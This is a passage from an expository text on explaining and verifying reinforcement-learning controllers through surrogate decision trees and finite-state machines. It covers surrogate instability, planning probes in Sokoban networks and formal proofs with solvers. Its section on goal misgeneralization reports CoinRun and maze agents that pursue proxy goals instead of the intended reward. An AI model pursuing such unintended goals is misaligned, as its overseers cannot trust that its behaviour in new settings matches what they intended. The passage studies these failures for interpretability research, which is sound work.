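One remedy is to add noise to the controller's actions while recording, as Al-Tamari and Kadour did. The environment still produces every recorded state, so they are all physically possible. But the noisy controller mostly reaches states near the usual path, and in Mountain Car no sequence of pushes leads to the empty corner.

Adding noise directly to the features can reach any part of the state space, but it also produces states that cannot exist. Burger tried it on census records with five numerical features, including capital gains and capital losses. About 73% of the generated records broke a physical constraint, for example by having a negative capital gain. Noise that preserved the correlations between the features did no better. The main reason is probably that capital gains and losses are both zero for most people. In these records, noise makes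 each value negative half the time, and at least one negative three quarters of the time. Controllers have similar features, such as a contact sensor that reads either 0 or 1. A tree trained on data generated this way may use up its leaves on states that never occur.

A more direct remedy is to choose regions and query the controller there. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) describe an algorithm that actively samples new points for the model to label as it grows the tree. They tested it on models including a cart-pole controller. A companion paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), proves under mild assumptions that, with enough generated data, the extracted tree converges to the exact greedy tree, the one that greedy splitting would produce without sampling error.

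Someone still has to choose where to sample. A single query at position 0.4 and velocity −0.06 distinguishes the twin from the original, but only if someone thinks to query that state. With two features, a fine grid would cover that corner anyway. But the Ms. Pac-Man agent has 16 features, so a grid of only ten values per feature has 10¹⁶ points.

If the gaps remain, the tree can at least show them. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) treats the confidence of a surrogate's leaf as an estimate of fidelity at that leaf. Confidence here is the share of the leaf's training states that have the leaf's action. This number is easy to print on every leaf, but a leaf with only one training state has a confidence of 100%, so the number of training states should appear next to it.

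Both numbers describe the leaf as a whole, and the leaf with the empty corner would look like one of the best supported in the Mountain Car tree. Also printing the range of each feature among the leaf's recorded states helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. The car is fast in the middle of the valley and slow at the ends of its swing, so a box drawn around its recorded states still has corners the car never visits.

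### Two changed states, another tree

Even with plenty of data, several trees may fit about equally well. Suppose a controller drives a car and brakes in 50 of 100 recorded states. The distance to the car ahead and the time until a collision at the current speeds both predict braking well, and they usually rise and fall together. A test on distance misclassifies 4 states and a test on time misclassifies 6. In each case, half of the misclassified states are ones where the controller brakes. The two tests have no errors in common.

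CART puts the distance test at the top because it has the lower impurity. Suppose we replace two of the 100 states, one with braking and one without. The time test was wrong in both old states, and the distance test is wrong in both new ones.

| | Distance test | Time test |
|---|---|---|
| Original data: states in the wrong group | 4 | 6 |
| Original data: impurity after the split | 0.077 | 0.113 |
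| Two states replaced: states in the wrong group | 6 | 4 |
| Two states replaced: impurity after the split | 0.113 | 0.077 |

The time test is now at the top. In a deeper tree, most of the tests below it would probably change too, because each branch would receive different states. A reader of one tree would conclude that the controller brakes according to distance, and a reader of the other that it brakes according to time, though the two one-test trees differ in fidelity by only two percentage points. If the original error rates are the true ones, the time test would fit better in about one in five new recordings of 100 states.

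Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, measured how often surrogate trees grown from the same model differ. They trained one random forest (a collection of trees that vote) on breast cancer data, then grew 100 surrogate trees of depth 3 from it, each on a new set of 1,000 generated points. The most common arrangement of features appeared in only 11% of the trees. Some trees tested the largest radius of the cell nuclei at the top and others tested the largest perimeter, though the two measurements give nearly the same information. On a mammogram dataset, the most common arrangement appeared in 44% of the trees.

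How different two trees are also depends on how one counts. Zhou and colleagues check whether both trees test the same features at the same nodes, ignoring the thresholds. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) instead compares how the trees divide up a separate set of data, and also how much the number of leaves varies between runs. A third way is to count how often the trees choose the same action. For the two braking trees, on the original 100 states, the three comparisons give very different impressions:

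| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Same feature at the top | no |
| Pairs of states that both trees group together or both separate | 82% |
| States with the same action | 90% |

If the tree will only predict actions, 90% may be good enough, but the first row matters most if people will use it to explain those actions.

### More data and its limits

An obvious cure for this instability is more data, and a surrogate can have as much as anyone is willing to generate. *Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that what people learn from a surrogate tree may depend more on the particular data than on the model. The method in that paper keeps generating data at each split until a new sample would probably lead to the same choice. Zhou and colleagues apply the same idea to whole trees. They keep the best candidate only if the number of generated points n satisfies roughly

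n > 2Z²σ² / d².

Here d is the gap in average loss between the best tree and a rival, σ² is the variance of that difference from point to point, and Z is 1.645 for a 5% risk that a new sample reverses the choice. If we count each wrong action as a loss of 1, the braking trees have d = 0.02 and σ² ≈ 0.1, so choosing between them takes about 1,350 states. If the gap were ten times smaller, it would take about 135,000. With several rivals, the risks add up, so it takes more states.

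With up to 100,000 points per run, the share of runs that produced the most common arrangement rose from 11% to 94% on the breast cancer data and from 44% to 100% on the mammogram data. The method from *Approximation Trees* did not produce a stable tree on the breast cancer data.

But a repeatable tree can still be wrong. The feature chosen for a split every time may not be the one the model uses, as with the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong.

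*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an extreme case in which two features are perfectly correlated, and the model tests one while the explanation tests the other. The explanation has perfect fidelity, and more data of the same kind can't reveal the mistake. If the features later become independent, the explanation may be right only half the time. This is also a coverage problem, because the explanation differs from a rival that tests the correct feature only in states that the data don't contain.

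Their remedy, ROPE, fits the explanation to shifted data as well, minimizing its error under the worst small change to a few features at a time. This gives a guarantee that ordinary fidelity does not. For models with a numerical output, Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that if the worst-case error averages at most ε and one feature changes by a small amount, the change in the explanation's output differs from the change in the model's output by at most 2ε on average.

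ROPE was tested on classifiers for bail, school and health records. Each explanation was built on data from one place, such as a state or a county, and tested on data from another. The fidelity of ROPE's explanations fell by 0% to 7%, while that of MUSE, an earlier rule-based method, fell by 21% to 23%. On the bail data, the fidelity of a set of ROPE rules fell from 0.82 to 0.77, and MUSE's fell from 0.75 to 0.59.

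For a controller, the single-feature tests described earlier could supply the shifted data. But the assurance covers only the shifts someone included, and the rule-producing version of ROPE tries only a random sample of those.

### Trustee

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool called Trustee that deals with rival trees by growing several and choosing the most typical. It needs only a trained model that it can query and a dataset, normally the one that trained the model. With the settings they suggest as a starting point, it works like this:

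1. Label the dataset with the model's own outputs.
2. Draw 30% of the data at random, and split it into a training part and a test part.
3. Fit a tree to the training part with CART, and find the test samples it gets wrong.
4. Add another copy of these samples to the dataset, so that they count for more in later rounds.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 50 rounds. This is the inner loop. Keep the tree with the highest fidelity and prune it to the ten branches that cover the most samples.
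6. Run the inner loop ten times. This is the outer loop. Return the tree that agrees most often, on average, with the other nine.

Step 4 resembles DAgger, but it takes its corrections from data Trustee already has. It never adds a new state, so it doesn't improve coverage.

To see whether the outer loop was necessary, Jacobs and colleagues ran the inner loop 50 times on one classifier. Most of the trees agreed closely with the others, but a few had average agreement as low as about 80%. The outer loop makes it unlikely that a user receives one of these outliers, but it can't correct an error that all ten trees share because they come from the same data. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) also selects typical trees, those closest to a collection grown from part of the data, and states the assumption that such trees are more stable.

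Jacobs and colleagues describe four published models in detail. Three are classifiers trained on labeled network traffic, and the fourth is an anomaly detector trained without labels. None is a policy, so their outputs don't affect which inputs come next.

A neural network had learned to recognize traffic that passes through a VPN, an encrypted connection, from the first 784 bytes of each session. Trustee's tree has only three tests, each on a single byte, and it matched the network on every test sample. Those three bytes have nothing to do with encryption, so the network had learned a shortcut. In the dataset, all the ordinary traffic has an extra header at the front that about 90% of the VPN traffic lacks, so the same byte position holds different information in the two classes.

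The researchers then overwrote these bytes in the VPN samples to look like ordinary traffic. Based on the tree, the network should have misclassified all of these samples. The table gives the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Bytes altered | Network's F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| The three bytes in the tree | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
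| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The tree had perfect fidelity, but the network didn't need any of the three bytes the tree tests. The tree's rule was just one of several that fitted the data. The tree was still useful because it led the researchers to the misaligned headers, and the last rows of the table confirm that the network depends on the early bytes.

Heartbleed is an attack that tricks a server into sending back part of its memory. A random forest detected it almost perfectly, and the top test in Trustee's tree used the length of the server's longest reply. When the researchers removed this feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. That time was high because the attacker in the dataset never closed the connection. The researchers then generated 1,000 new attacks that did close it, and the forest detected none of them. The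 replies in these attacks were about as long as before, so the tree's top test should still have labeled them as Heartbleed. The clue to the failure came from removing the tree's top feature and checking the next best one, which seems a good habit with any surrogate.

**Malicious traffic.** Another classifier takes each bit of the packet headers as a feature, 4,480 in all. Its tree first tests bits of a counter that each router along the way lowers by one. In the dataset, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the counter's value separated the two. The researchers repeatedly removed the most prominent features and retrained the classifier, and its F1 score was still 0.990 when only one header field remained. On real traffic from a university campus, the original classifier's average F1 score was 0.282, and it detected none of the 1,344 denial-of-service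 flows.

Kitsune, an anomaly detector, gives each packet a score for how unusual it is. A tree with three leaves reproduced its scores on one attack with an R² of 0.94, using only the amount of traffic. When the researchers spaced out the attacker's packets, the scores fell into the range of harmless traffic, which supported the tree's explanation.

Jacobs and colleagues also list Pensieve, the video-streaming controller that Metis turned into a tree. It is the only reinforcement learning policy among their cases. They report a fidelity of 0.99 and the diagnosis "potential out-of-distribution samples", meaning that Pensieve might fail on inputs unlike its training data. They leave the details to a technical report.

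In January 2025, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues followed this up with an editorial note, *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, on nine models from eight papers, again including Pensieve. They call a model credible if it works in new settings and people understand its decisions, and they conclude that none of the nine meets this standard. In every case they trace the problem to the training data. But the note contains no separate findings on Pensieve, and they say their work with Trustee has mainly concerned supervised learning.

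Better evidence about Pensieve comes from running it on unfamiliar connections. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares it with a simple rule that chooses the bitrate from the amount of video in the buffer. Pensieve does better than the rule when the test connections resemble the training ones, but typically does worse when they differ, sometimes by a large margin.

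## Perception, memory, planning and aims

Even a tree that matches its controller in every possible state records only which action the controller takes in each state. Two controllers can choose the same actions but arrive at them in quite different ways.

Two controllers for Mountain Car can choose the same action in every state even though only one of them predicts the consequences of its actions. The first compares the velocity with zero, as the one-test tree does. The second calculates the speed that each push would produce on level ground and picks the push that gives the highest speed, or right if there is a tie. As with the network and its twin, their recordings are identical, so CART grows the same tree for both. But here even querying the controllers in extra states doesn't distinguish them, because they choose the same actions there too.

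VIPER also uses the controller's value estimates to weight the training states. Two networks that act identically can have different value estimates, so their VIPER trees may differ too, but only because of the different weights.

### Pixels and features

Bastani and colleagues trained a decision tree to imitate a Pong network that takes images as input. The tree's inputs are instead the position and velocity of the ball, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's paddle. The network would have to compute these numbers from pixels, and it may not compute them at all.

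Two frames can give the tree the same numbers but have different pixels, for example because the picture has faded. The tree must choose the same action for both frames, but the network may choose different ones, so the tree doesn't show how the network would respond to a faded screen.

The opponent's paddle is also missing from the list. If this network relied on that paddle, as other Pong agents did, the tree could not show it. The tree would probably test the ball's height instead, since that paddle and the ball are almost always at the same height.

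The trees that Qian and colleagues grew for Ms. Pac-Man have the opposite problem. They use 16 unnamed features from the agent's own image-processing layers, so they are closer to what the network computes but harder to understand. The example path through features 13, 7 and 11 ends in action 7, and 99.7% of the 76,141 recorded states in that leaf have this action. The path is easy to follow, but it doesn't show whether feature 13 concerns a ghost, a pellet or a wall.

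Qian and colleagues also gave the path to a language model and asked for a reason in terms of the game. The model's output was that feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two features were below theirs. Qian and colleagues list this loss of meaning as a limitation of their method.

The LunarLander tree is much easier to understand because its features are physical quantities. One path applies when the vertical velocity is below −0.1 and the rate of turn is below 0.02, and it ends in "fire the main engine". The lander is falling, and the engine slows it down.

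One could interpret feature 13 by editing the frames, such as by removing a ghost or moving a pellet, and watching how the feature changes. Concept bottlenecks like those in the Pong study avoid the need for this, but only in agents built with them.

### A controller that remembers

As Saulières explains, many agents receive an observation that contains only part of the information in the full state. An agent can make up for some of the missing information by remembering earlier observations. Recurrent networks do this with a list of numbers that they update at every step.

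In a hypothetical two-step task, a lamp first shows red or green, equally often, and the agent has to wait. The lamp then goes dark, and the agent has to press the button of the colour it saw. A recurrent controller can get this right every time. A tree that reads only the current observation gets the same input, "dark", at the second step whichever colour was shown, so it always presses the same button and is wrong in half of the episodes.

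For any controller, the fidelity of such a tree is at most

F_max = Σ d(o) · max P(a | o), with the maximum taken over the actions a,

where d(o) is the share of steps with observation o, and P(a | o) is how often the controller takes action a when it receives o. In the lamp task this is ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 75%. More data and more depth don't raise the limit. The tree's leaf for "dark" contains red and green presses in equal numbers, which is also what a controller that presses buttons at random would produce. The tree therefore doesn't show whether the controller remembers anything.

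With the previous observation added as a feature, a tree with three leaves can solve the lamp task. But if the lamp stays dark for 50 steps before the agent may press, the tree needs 50 past observations. If the delay has no limit, no fixed number of past observations is enough.

A finite-state machine handles delays better. It has a fixed set of memory states, each with its own action, and each observation determines which state comes next. The original lamp task needs three states: "wait", "press red" and "press green". If a bell marks the end of the delay, five states are enough for a delay of any length.

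Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract such machines from trained networks:

1. Run the network and record its memory and the features it computes from each observation.
2. Train two small networks, one for the memory and one for the features. Each compresses its input into a short code made of −1, 0 and 1, then reconstructs the input from the code.
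3. Insert both into the original network, so that everything it remembers or observes passes through a code. If its play gets worse, train it further to match the original network's action probabilities.
4. Run the altered network and list the codes that occur. Each memory code becomes a memory state, and each feature code becomes an observation symbol.
5. Merge memory states where this doesn't change the machine's behaviour.

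They first tried this on artificial tasks where they knew the smallest correct machine. One task required no memory. Another gave no useful observations, so the agent had to count steps. A third required both observations and memory. They tested four combinations of code lengths on each task, and the method found the smallest machine in 11 of the 12 cases.

Among the Atari games, the machine for Pong had only three memory states, one per action, and scored the maximum of 21. The latest observation alone determined its next action, so it needed no memory. The machine for Bowling did not use the screen. It played a fixed opening and then repeated a loop of actions. In Freeway, the agent moved up at every step.

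Like decision trees, the method can miss rare situations. In Breakout, the original network scored 773, while the best machine scored 423. After clearing the first wall of bricks, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the machine didn't press it.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that merging memory states can hide how a machine works. They kept the large, unmerged machines and looked for decision points, the memory states where the next step depends on the observation. They then removed branches one at a time, sending the machine down the most common branch instead, and restored a branch if removing it lowered the score too much. The table shows some results for the larger of the two code sizes they tried.

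| Task | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
| Space Invaders | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| LunarLander | 249 | 230 | 204.9 | 197.3 |

In all seven Atari games, no decision points remained, so a fixed sequence of actions was enough. Such a sequence was possible because the games had no randomness. CartPole and LunarLander start differently each time, and the machines still needed observations in them.

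The cuts show what the game requires, not necessarily what the network does. In Pong, the network did respond to the screen. At the start of each round, it selected one of several loops of actions based on a tiny difference in the ball's position between odd and even rounds. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who picks one of two equally good roads by checking whether the temperature is odd or even.

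One study's Pong machine needs no memory and the other's needs no observations, but both kinds can come from the same network. With the smaller code size, the full Pong machine was a fixed sequence of 383 memory states with no decision points. After merging, it had three memory states and used the observations to choose between them. Both versions scored 21. In a game that always unfolds the same way, the step number and the picture on the screen carry nearly the same information, so a machine can use either.

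A tree has the same difficulty. It could probably copy the Bowling agent well by testing positions on the screen, and a reader would conclude that the agent watches the ball. A random delay in the game would expose the mistake, because the agent would carry on with its sequence.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers trained a recurrent network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on this game from rewards alone, without giving it a planning program or a model of the game. The network runs its three layers three times before each move.

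In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a DRC network to find out whether it plans. They count it as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The network behaves as if it plans. For example, six extra steps of computing time at the start of a level raise its success rate by 4.7%. But they point out that learned rules of thumb could also produce such behaviour, which is why they examined the network's internals.

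The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict "never". The probes had only 160 parameters each, and both were much more accurate than similar probes that read the board itself. This suggests that the information was already in the network and not computed by the probes.

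Together, the predictions for all the squares trace routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes change before the agent moved. In one level, the network first laid out a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When they made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes gradually came closer to what it later did.

To test whether the network uses these routes, they built levels with a short and a long way to the goal, where the agent normally takes the short one. They changed the network's internal numbers so that the probes would output "never" along the short way and the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they also made random changes of similar size to the same numbers.

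| Change | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, using the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, using the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on harder levels. A probe predicted the direction of box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the planned direction of a box changed its actual direction 49.3% of the time on average, or 82.5% if any one of the sensible alternatives counts as a success. The probe for the agent's own route was also fairly accurate, but changing the planned route changed the actual route only 7.1% of the time on average. A probe can therefore find information that has little influence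 on the network's actions.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain part of this difference in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found the plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them store planned movements. A high number in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The channels for the agent's own path matter only while it isn't pushing a box.

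When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%.

The network's weights build a plan by extending paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both paths stayed active. After they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

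This is strong evidence that the network makes and revises plans, at least in Sokoban. The 2025 paper found the same mechanisms in four more networks. It is less clear whether the process counts as a search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigns a value to each rival plan and picks the best, though they reported low confidence in this negative result. They later found that the network does choose between plans, but through a cruder competition between paths.

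A surrogate tree for this agent would test which squares contain walls, boxes and targets, and each leaf would give the next move. Even if the tree matched every move, it would not represent the agent's planned route. Someone with a copy of the game could still run the tree forward to predict the agent's moves and where the boxes end up, without knowing the plan. But the tree wouldn't show that the agent had considered and dropped a blocked route, or which of the agent's weights to strengthen for larger boards.

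A tree that reads only the board cannot copy this network perfectly. The network sometimes walks in a circle before an important push, and its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. The circles seem to give it more time to compute. A tree that matched every step of a circle would return to the same board, output the same first step and repeat the circle forever.

### One policy, many aims

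People also want to know what an agent is trying to achieve. Its policy can't settle this, because many different rewards make the same policy the best one. In Mountain Car, let Φ be any number attached to each state, with Φ = 0 at the flag. Add a bonus to the reward at every step:

new reward = −1 + Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).

In an episode that reaches the flag, the bonuses cancel except for −Φ(start), which is the same for every route, so adding them doesn't change which policy is best among those that reach the flag. Along the way, the car gets a bonus for climbing if Φ rises with height and a penalty for climbing if Φ falls with height. The fastest way to the flag is best in both cases, so a tree that describes it can't show which reward the designer used.

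The ambiguity does no harm here, but it matters when two aims lead to the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in CoinRun, a video game where the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end.

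They call this goal misgeneralization: an agent remains capable in a new setting but seems to pursue a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. They describe the inference from behaviour to goals with Bayes' rule. If R is a possible reward and τ is a recorded episode, then

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) · P(R).

In the training levels, a reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the end give the same total in every episode. P(τ | R) is then the same for both rewards, so the episodes aren't evidence for one over the other. Someone who thought the coin was twice as likely as the end to be the goal before watching the agent should still think so after a million training episodes.

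Success in the new levels can also mislead, because the coin is often on the agent's way. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

A surrogate tree could help expose the proxy. If its rule is "jump if there is an obstacle ahead, otherwise run right", with no test of the coin's position, one would suspect that the coin doesn't affect the agent's actions. One could check this by moving the coin and querying the network, as with the opponent's paddle in Pong. But a tree grown only from training levels could just as well test the coin's position, because the coin and the end of the level always appear together.

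Even a correct rule such as "run right" is compatible with several aims. The agent might be moving right for its own sake or heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to distinguish these aims, and the results favoured moving right. They also found that the part of the network that estimates future reward had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions. A tree fitted to the actions contains no information about those estimates.

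In another game used by Langosco and colleagues, the agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. A tree with the rule "if there is a key nearby, fetch it" would look like a sensible way to open chests. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

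Sometimes the new setting involves a choice that the tree has no features for. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A tree that tests only the direction of the target can't represent the choice between colour and shape.

Knowing how the agent was trained gives some evidence about its goal that the tree alone doesn't provide. In CoinRun, it helps to know whether the coin moved around during training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere.

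Looking inside the network can provide evidence too. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the Sokoban agent's network extends routes from both ends and prefers short ones because their ends meet sooner. Its plan channels don't represent the length of a route. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. An observer who knew only that the agent tends to take short routes and that the reward subtracts 0.1 for every step would conclude that it tries to save steps, so they would not have expected it to take the longer route.

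### When behaviour is enough

For many purposes, it doesn't matter how a controller arrives at its actions. Whether a Pong controller ever misses the ball depends on how the ball and paddle move and on which action the controller takes in each state. Bastani and colleagues define correctness for a simplified Pong in these terms. If two controllers take the same actions, they both pass or both fail, even if one plans and the other looks up its moves in a table. Similarly, someone auditing a lift controller wants to know whether the lift ever moves with its doors open, and doesn't need to know how the controller represents doors.

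This reply holds if the controller won't change, the audit covers every state that can occur, and each state's description includes everything that affects the action, such as a recurrent network's memory or the image given to a network that takes camera input. An audit of the CoinRun agent could correctly conclude that it reaches the coin, as long as the coin stays at the end of the level.

Further training breaks the first condition. Two networks that act identically now can have different weights, so the same training may change them in different ways. An auditor who approved both based on their behaviour would then have to test each again.

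## Proofs about the tree, and putting the tree in charge

A program can often check a decision tree's behavior in every possible state within seconds, even when there are infinitely many states.

### Why a solver can check a tree

The path to a leaf is a list of inequalities, and a state reaches the leaf exactly when it satisfies all of them. In the six-leaf tree for the invented Mountain Car network, for example, one of the "push right" leaves covers the states with

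position < −0.8, velocity < 0 and velocity ≥ −0.005.

To check whether this tree ever pushes right while the car is moving left faster than 0.01, we add the inequality velocity < −0.01. It contradicts the last one in the list, so this leaf contains no such state. The other two "push right" leaves require a velocity of at least zero, so they contain none either. These three short checks prove that the tree never pushes right in any of the infinitely many states where the car is moving left that fast. Programs called solvers do this automatically for much longer lists of inequalities.

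A network of ReLU units also consists of linear pieces, but each unit can be on or off, so 128 hidden units allow up to 2¹²⁸ combinations. Most of them are impossible, but a solver still has to rule them out.

Bastani and colleagues built VIPER to produce trees they could verify, and they compared how long it took to check a tree and a neural network on the Atari game Pong. They computed a policy's robustness at a state, which is the largest ε such that the action stays the same when every feature changes by up to ε. For a tree, this is the distance to the nearest leaf with a different action. Computing this took under 2.9 seconds per state for the 769-node tree. Reluplex, a solver for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the same five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

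But the two sets of timings are for different policies. The tree copied a network that reads the screen's pixels, while Reluplex examined a separate network trained on numerical features. The tree's robustness therefore doesn't show that either network is robust. Similarly, in the Mountain Car example, the one-test tree and the invented network had different counterfactuals in a state where both push left.

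### A losing start in toy Pong

Robustness concerns one decision at a time. Proving that an agent never loses a game also requires the equations that govern the game, which Bastani and colleagues did not have for Atari Pong. They wrote a simplified version in which a ball bounces around a box 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The paddle extends 4 units on either side of its centre. The ball can reverse its vertical direction, but its vertical speed stays constant at a value between 1 and 2 units per step.

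The proof works like this:

1. Claim that a ball that starts in the upper half of the box is back in the upper half within 40 steps, the time the slowest ball needs to go down and up again. If this is true, it applies again after each return, so the player never loses.
2. Divide the states into regions in which the tree's action is fixed and the ball and paddle move by one linear formula. Write each step as "if the state is in this region, the next state is given by this formula".
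3. Chain 40 such steps together and add the opposite of the claim, that the ball starts in the upper half and does not return.
4. Ask a solver, here one called Z3, for numbers that satisfy everything at once. If there are none, the claim is proved. If there are some, they describe a losing game.

The original network averaged the maximum 250 steps over 50 test games. VIPER's copy, a tree with 31 nodes, also played perfectly in tests. But Z3 found a starting position from which the tree loses. When the ball begins near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle moves back and forth and can miss it.

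The network did not lose from this start, but Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether it loses from others. Fifty games without a loss are consistent with a loss rate of up to about 6%.

Before the repair, anyone who took the tree for the network would have blamed the network for a fault that only the tree had. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding a test at the top that picks a safer action in the problem region, and they used Z3 to prove that the repaired tree never loses. It would also be a mistake to extend that proof to the network, which may act differently from the tree in any state where nobody has compared the two. They also used Z3 to prove that the original tree never loses if the paddle is one unit longer, but this proof doesn't cover the network either.

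Each check took less than five seconds. Their proof for cart-pole was just as quick but covers less. It shows only that a tree with one test keeps the pole up for the first ten steps of a 200-step episode, if the cart starts near rest and moves according to a linear approximation of the physics. For any policy, a proof of this kind is reliable only to the extent that the model of the environment is accurate.

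They also tried to prove that the cart-pole system is stable, meaning that it settles back to upright after a small disturbance. Neither the tree nor the network it was copied from was stable. Both still earned the maximum return because the reward only requires that the pole not fall. A tree copied from a different controller, designed for stability, passed the test for small disturbances. The first tree's failure matched its network's, but establishing that required examining the network separately.

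### How much of a proof carries over

If the tree and the network rarely disagree, a proof about the tree should imply something about the network, and for deterministic policies we can work out how much it implies.

Start both policies from the same state and give them the same luck, meaning that any random events in the environment turn out the same way. They pass through identical states until the first step at which they choose different actions. If no such step occurs in an episode, either both violate the safety property or neither does. The network can therefore violate it while the tree does not only in episodes where they disagree at least once:

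P(network violates) ≤ P(tree violates) + P(at least one disagreement).

Let ε be the share of steps on which they disagree. An episode of T steps then has Tε disagreements on average, and the chance of at least one cannot exceed that average, so

P(network violates) ≤ P(tree violates) + Tε.

One can measure ε on the states visited by either the network or the tree, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement.

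No better bound is possible from ε alone. Suppose a tree never crashes and disagrees with the network on one step in 1,000, with at most one disagreement per 200-step episode. If the network crashes every time they disagree, it crashes in 20% of episodes, which equals the bound. To keep the added risk to at most 1% over 200 steps, the two may disagree on at most one step in 20,000.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. The one-test tree and the invented Mountain Car network agree in 96% of the states the network visits, but they disagree at nearly every reversal, so almost every episode contains a disagreement. The bound therefore rules out no outcome, even though both policies get the car to the flag.

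The proof about the tree may add nothing if we estimate the disagreement by running the network. If the tree never violates the property, the network can violate it only in episodes where the two disagree. The test runs therefore contain at least as many episodes with disagreements as episodes with violations, so counting the violations gives an equal or better limit on the network's risk without using a tree.

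The proof helps when we know by other means that the tree and the network agree, as with the exact trees of Chang and colleagues, where ε = 0. We can then keep the network in control and use the tree only for checking. In their tests, this made verification up to 21 times faster for Mountain Car and twice as fast for CartPole.

### A team of drones

The June 2026 study *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* is a good test of the bound. Its networks control five simulated drones on a 20-by-20 grid. The drones have to capture three fixed targets within 200 steps, and they can send each other messages chosen from 128 codes.

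A tree grown from the drones' raw observations, which are 14 numbers each, agreed with a drone's network in only 78.2% of test states. The researchers designed 50 features to replace the raw observations. Agreement rose to 89.4% with features about positions and distances, to 94.7% after adding features about messages, and to 97.9% after adding features about the task. The resulting trees have about 1,800 tests each and are meant for a computer to check. The researchers suggest that human auditors read only extracts of 8 to 15 nodes.

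With 2.1% disagreement over 200 steps, the bound adds 0.021 × 200 = 4.2 to the tree's probability of a violation. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative, as the researchers acknowledge. The added term already exceeds 1 after 48 steps. Fidelity is also measured for one drone at a time. If each of five drones disagrees with its tree at that rate, the added term becomes 21.

They checked the trees with PRISM, a program that computes the probability of events in a random process, instead of relying on the bound. They then simulated the original networks to see whether the results matched. They set thresholds for 18 properties, of which five concern safety, six progress on the task and seven cooperation. The trees met 16 of the thresholds, including all five for safety. The trees missed the threshold for dividing up roles and the one for capturing all three targets, which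 they did in 43.8% of episodes, short of the required 50%.

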